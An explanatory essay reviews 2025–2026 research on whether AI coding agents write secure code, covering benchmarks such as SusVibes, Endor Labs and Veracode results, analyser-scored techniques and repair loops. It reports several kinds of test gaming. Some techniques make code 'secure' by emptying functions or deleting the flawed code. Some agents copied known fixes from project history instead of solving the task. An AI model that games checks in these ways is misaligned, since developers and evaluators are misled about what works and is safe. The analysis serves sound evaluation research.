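Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from mistakes that people had made in real projects. Vibe coding means describing what a program should do and accepting a model's code with little review. To make a task, Zhao and colleagues do the following:

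1. Find a change to an open-source Python project that fixed a vulnerability and added tests.
2. Go back to the version before the fix and have an agent delete the whole feature that contained the flaw.
3. Have another agent write a request for that feature, with no mention of security.
4. Use the project's earlier tests as functional tests, and the tests that came with the fix as security tests.
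5. Run both sets on three versions of the project. The version without the feature has to fail both, the vulnerable version has to pass only the functional tests, and the fixed version has to pass both.

People also check the security tests and rewrite any that would reject a secure solution only because it differs from the developers' solution. The 186 tasks cover 79 types of weakness. They involve much more code than adding a missing length check, with reference solutions averaging 175 lines in projects of about 236,000 lines.

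A very small mistake can decide whether a model's code is secure. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) describes a task from the Vyper compiler. When a program assigned an array a value that referred to the array itself, the compiler stored the new length before copying the data, so a later check used the wrong length and allowed an access outside the array. The developers fixed this by storing the length after the data. If a model writes those two lines in the wrong order, the compiler still passes every functional test.

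### Results in 2026

The best agent in Zhao and colleagues' original experiments, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks and working, secure code for 11.8%.

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov published a study of four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study used 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short pieces of code. The security company Checkmarx initiated and paid for the study, but Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* states that Kabanov's organisation controlled the design and conclusions.

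The models wrote working code 83–95% of the time. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that 24–36% of all answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was meant to expose. Checkmarx gives 24–36% as the secure share of the *working* code, in which case about 20–34% of all answers would be both working and secure. Checkmarx's version fits better with Lagonsin's statement that two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers contained the flaw.

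In several cases that Kabanov examined, a model's planning notes described the right defence, but the code left it out. This is further evidence that a lack of knowledge isn't the only problem.

Endor Labs has published more recent results. It sells a security product for coding agents, so it also benefits when agents appear insecure. Its benchmark extends SusVibes. The company tells the agents to follow good security practice but doesn't tell them to expect a flaw.

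| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
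| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The best secure score on this benchmark rose from 24.0% in April to 37.4% in September, so security is improving quickly by this measure. How often a model's code works is a poor predictor of how often it is secure. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had the same functional score in Cursor, but GPT-5.5's code was secure more than twice as often.

Haynes notes that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same share of working code that is secure, and suggests that this reflects the difficulty of the problem more than a weakness in either model. But two similar scores don't show that models are approaching a limit. Fable 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol also had similar shares, at about 30%, and their successors scored well above that.

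Endor Labs' scoring removes some of the faults of patching benchmarks. According to *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), it leaves out tasks whose security tests require details a programmer would be very unlikely to guess. It also takes away credit when an agent found the original fix in the project's history, on the web or in its own memory. This happened 38 times with Opus 5, 17 times with Fable 5.1 and never with Astra. Going by the published percentages, each system's score covers 179 tasks, so Opus 5 had copied or recalled the fix in about a fifth of them.

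Compagna gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 36.9% where Haynes gives 37.4%, a difference of one task.

Results in other languages look similar, although the models are older. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) tested five agents, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 105 tasks from C and C++ projects. The best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks.

Veracode, another company that sells security testing, reports much higher figures. It asks models for code in four languages and checks the code for four kinds of flaw. The average pass rate was 56% in July (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*). By late October it had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73% (Vonk, 2026, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*).

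Nearly all of that gain was in avoiding log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records. Models already avoided weak cryptography 87% of the time and SQL injection (user input that changes a database command) 83% of the time, and neither figure changed much. The pass rate for cross-site scripting rose only from 15% to 18%. Vonk notes that Veracode's announcements don't give the number of tasks for each flaw, so it is hard to tell how much a change of a few points means.

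GPT-5.5 scored 68% in Veracode's summer test, according to *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), but 22–24% in Endor Labs' benchmark. The same model can seem fairly safe or very unsafe depending on the test. Veracode's test checks for four familiar flaws, while SusVibes covers dozens of types inside large projects and also requires the code to work.

### Comparing models with human programmers

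None of these scores shows whether models write less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues keep a task in SusVibes only if the developers' original version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so the developers would score 100% for working code and 0% for secure code. Every agent in Endor Labs' table has a higher security score than that.

That comparison would be unfair to the developers, because the benchmark contains only their failures. Suppose they write 1,000 features and 50 of them have a security flaw. A researcher turns those 50 into a benchmark and tests two models:

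| | Flaws in the 50 benchmark tasks | Flaws in the other 950 features | Total flaws | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Model X | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Model Y | 30 | 200 | 230 | 40% |

Both models score 40%, but model X's code is as safe overall as the developers' code, while model Y produces more than four times as many flaws. The benchmark can't distinguish the models because it doesn't test the other 950 features.

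The secure scores also overstate security in one respect, because the tests check only for the flaw that the researchers expect. SusVibes has an average of 3.5 security tests per task. A model could write `parse_name` with a correct length check, pass the overflow test, and still put the name into a database command without checking it for SQL injection.

In a fair comparison, people and models would write the same features under similar conditions, and their code would go through the same security tests. Counting flaws might still not be enough. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites research comparing people and models, which found that models make their own types of security mistakes. A reviewer who knows what people usually get wrong could miss some of these.

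The human figure from Trail of Bits, that 12.5% of clients' first fixes were incomplete, covers repairs to known flaws. It doesn't measure how often people introduce flaws in new code.

Studies of real applications avoid the problem of artificial tasks. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collects applications, identifies the vibe-coded ones, and has several AI agents audit their code. It then removes duplicate findings and validates the rest. Such an audit can show how common and severe the discovered flaws are, but it will miss any that the agents can't find. To show that vibe coding caused the flaws, researchers would also have to audit similar applications written by people.

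Reports of actual incidents provide some evidence of harm. Zhao and colleagues mention vibe-coded applications that exposed secret keys or had faulty login systems, and attackers had already exploited some of them. But nobody knows how many vibe-coded applications exist, so we can't calculate how common these incidents are.

Benchmarks of unreviewed code may also be a poor guide to the security of the code companies release. According to Checkmarx, Google reports that AI generates about 75% of its new code and that engineers review it. The security of that code depends on the reviewers as well as the model.

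### Techniques that make code look secure

Techniques for making models write more secure code can look better than they are when security and function are tested separately. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai and colleagues examined four such techniques on more than 2,300 Python tasks, measuring security and function on the same programs. Most earlier studies had used different tasks for each.

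One of the techniques, PromSec, rewrites the prompt until a static analysis tool finds no flaws in the answer. The table shows its effect on GPT-3.5 across 1,140 tasks. Bearer and Bandit are static analysis tools, like CodeQL.

| | GPT-3.5 alone | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings from Bearer | 64% | 73% |
| No warnings from Bandit | 75% | 85% |
| Passes all functional tests | 51% | 32% |
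| Passes all functional tests with no warnings from any of the three tools | 32% | 24% |

With PromSec, GPT-3.5 produced fewer programs that both worked and had no warnings than it did without help, even though the first two rows alone make the code look safer.

Dai and colleagues then read DeepSeek-Coder programs that had worked but contained a flaw until the techniques turned them into apparently secure code that no longer worked. In 60–92% of these cases, depending on the technique, the flaw disappeared because the technique had removed the code around it. One task was to create a set of files containing random numbers. The "secure" answer kept the import lines and the function's name but left the function empty. Patch C does much the same to `parse_name`.

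*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, a later study, found an even larger gap. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's output secure, but only 15.5% also worked and satisfied the other analysers.

The security score also depends on the analyser. On one set of programs from Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeQL gave a score of 99%, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. Dai and colleagues checked a small sample of another model's programs by hand and judged 21 vulnerable. CodeQL caught 2 of the 21, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Llama 3.3, a language model they used as a fourth checker, caught all 21 but also flagged every safe program in the sample.

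Analysers have particular trouble detecting missing checks. *SPLASH* (2026) explains that a rule can match dangerous code, but an absent permission check often leaves nothing to match. Some researchers now describe their CodeQL scores more cautiously. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), for example, treats its scores as a proxy for security and adds a benchmark that uses a second analyser.

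Human labels can be wrong too. Dai and colleagues' main example of a flaw that CodeQL missed is a program that runs a user-supplied backup script without checking it for malicious commands. But the task was to run that script, and a program that refused would have failed, so CodeQL may have been right to report nothing.

Models can make the same mistake when they follow an analyser's advice. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from other machines so that the tests can reach it. Semgrep warns against this setting. When Lunghi and colleagues passed such warnings to three models and told them to prioritise the task, the models still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. The resulting servers failed the functional tests, but the attacks also failed because they couldn't connect. A study that counted only successful attacks would have recorded an improvement in security.

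Dai and colleagues tested small or old models. Current models may be less likely to delete the code they are supposed to write, but the scoring problem would remain, because an empty function passes any test that only checks for flaws.

### Whether repair loops make AI-written code safer

In a repair loop, a model writes a program, something checks it for flaws, and the model fixes whatever the check finds. A developer who can find the flaws has good reason to work this way, because models repair known flaws much more reliably than they avoid flaws when writing new code.

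*Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code*, a March 2026 study by Cheng Cheng, uses three versions of a web application for running courses, written in Python, JavaScript and PHP. Together they have 37 functional tests and 26 security tests. ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 each tried to fix all 26 security failures, making 52 attempts in total.

| | Security test passes | Security test passes and nothing else breaks |
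|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| One round | 16 of 52 (31%) | 16 of 52 (31%) |
| Up to two rounds | 40 of 52 (77%) | 37 of 52 (71%) |

The second round more than doubled the number of successful repairs. ChatGPT-5 improved most on the Python version, where it fixed none of the seven flaws in the first round and four by the end of the second.

Cheng kept only security tests that failed at the start, so the zeros in the first row don't measure how insecure the applications were, and any successful repair was bound to count as an improvement. The models also saw the failing test before each repair. This is realistic for a developer who already has such a test, but it leaves out the hardest part of securing new code, which is thinking of the attack.

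The second round also gave the models more of the application's code when they had needed it, so some of the gain may come from that code rather than from learning that the first repair had failed.

Cheng also looked at the models' own reports of what was wrong. When asked about a whole application, the models named 8 to 10 of the ten categories in a standard list of web security risks. A report that covers nearly every category will nearly always include the right one, so it does little to help a programmer decide what to fix.

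The reports on individual failures were more specific, and each included a repair plan. But a clear plan did not mean that the model had found the cause. Of the 52 first-round repairs, 36 failed, and 32 of those targeted the wrong place in the code.

Repairs broke working features in only three of the six combinations of model and language, and one functional test failed in each of those three. Cheng didn't measure whether the repairs introduced new security flaws. The tests could hardly have detected any, since all 26 security tests failed at the start and none could go from passing to failing.

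Lunghi and colleagues tested loops that don't depend on a security test written in advance. On RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks, they compared several ways of helping DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Method | Working and secure | Output compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 52.5% | 1× |
| Self-Refine: the model criticises and revises its own program | 63.5% | 18.3× |
| Steering: an analyser checks each line, and after a warning the model rewrites the code from that point | 64.4% | 1.7× |
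| FDSP: the model gets an analyser's report on the whole program and tries several fixes | 66.2% | 9.8× |

All three methods helped, and Steering did so with few resources. Self-Refine came within three percentage points of FDSP without using an analyser. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the model look at its code again.

RiskyPy favours analysers because its makers chose tasks for which an analyser had flagged a model's solution. On another benchmark, SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs, so the models had almost nothing to act on. No method outperformed the unaided models on all three of the study's benchmarks.

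Scoring the results with the analyser that guided the model would have hidden these limits. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, the analyser-guided methods produced significantly more working programs with no analyser warnings. The scores from a separate judge, which Lunghi and colleagues had checked against human labels, showed a significant security gain in only two of the 12.

Kabanov's results are the best evidence for developers who don't know what flaw to expect. Lagonsin reports that asking a model to list likely threats before writing code raised the share of secure and working answers to 43–49%, and that a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. The two steps together cost four to five times as much as generating the code alone. Telling the model to follow good security practice raised SusVibes scores by only 1 to 8 percentage points, and asking it to reason harder halved the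 number of working solutions without improving security.

Hints helped less when the SusVibes developers tried them in 2025. Naming the type of weakness to avoid, or asking the agent to identify it, improved security by only about 3 percentage points and lowered the share of working code by up to 7 points, according to slides by Zhao. The newer models may be better at using such information, or a full list of threats and a separate review may help more than a one-line hint.

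Even in Kabanov's best result, almost half the tasks end without secure, working code, and a developer can't tell which ones. Running Fable 5.1 on Endor Labs' tasks cost $672 and produced 156 working patches, 67 of them secure. Haynes estimates that reviewing all 156 to find the secure ones would cost $7,800 if an engineer earning $100 an hour spent half an hour on each. A cheaper model would barely reduce the total. A repair loop would save much more if it could reliably identify the patches that no longer need human review.
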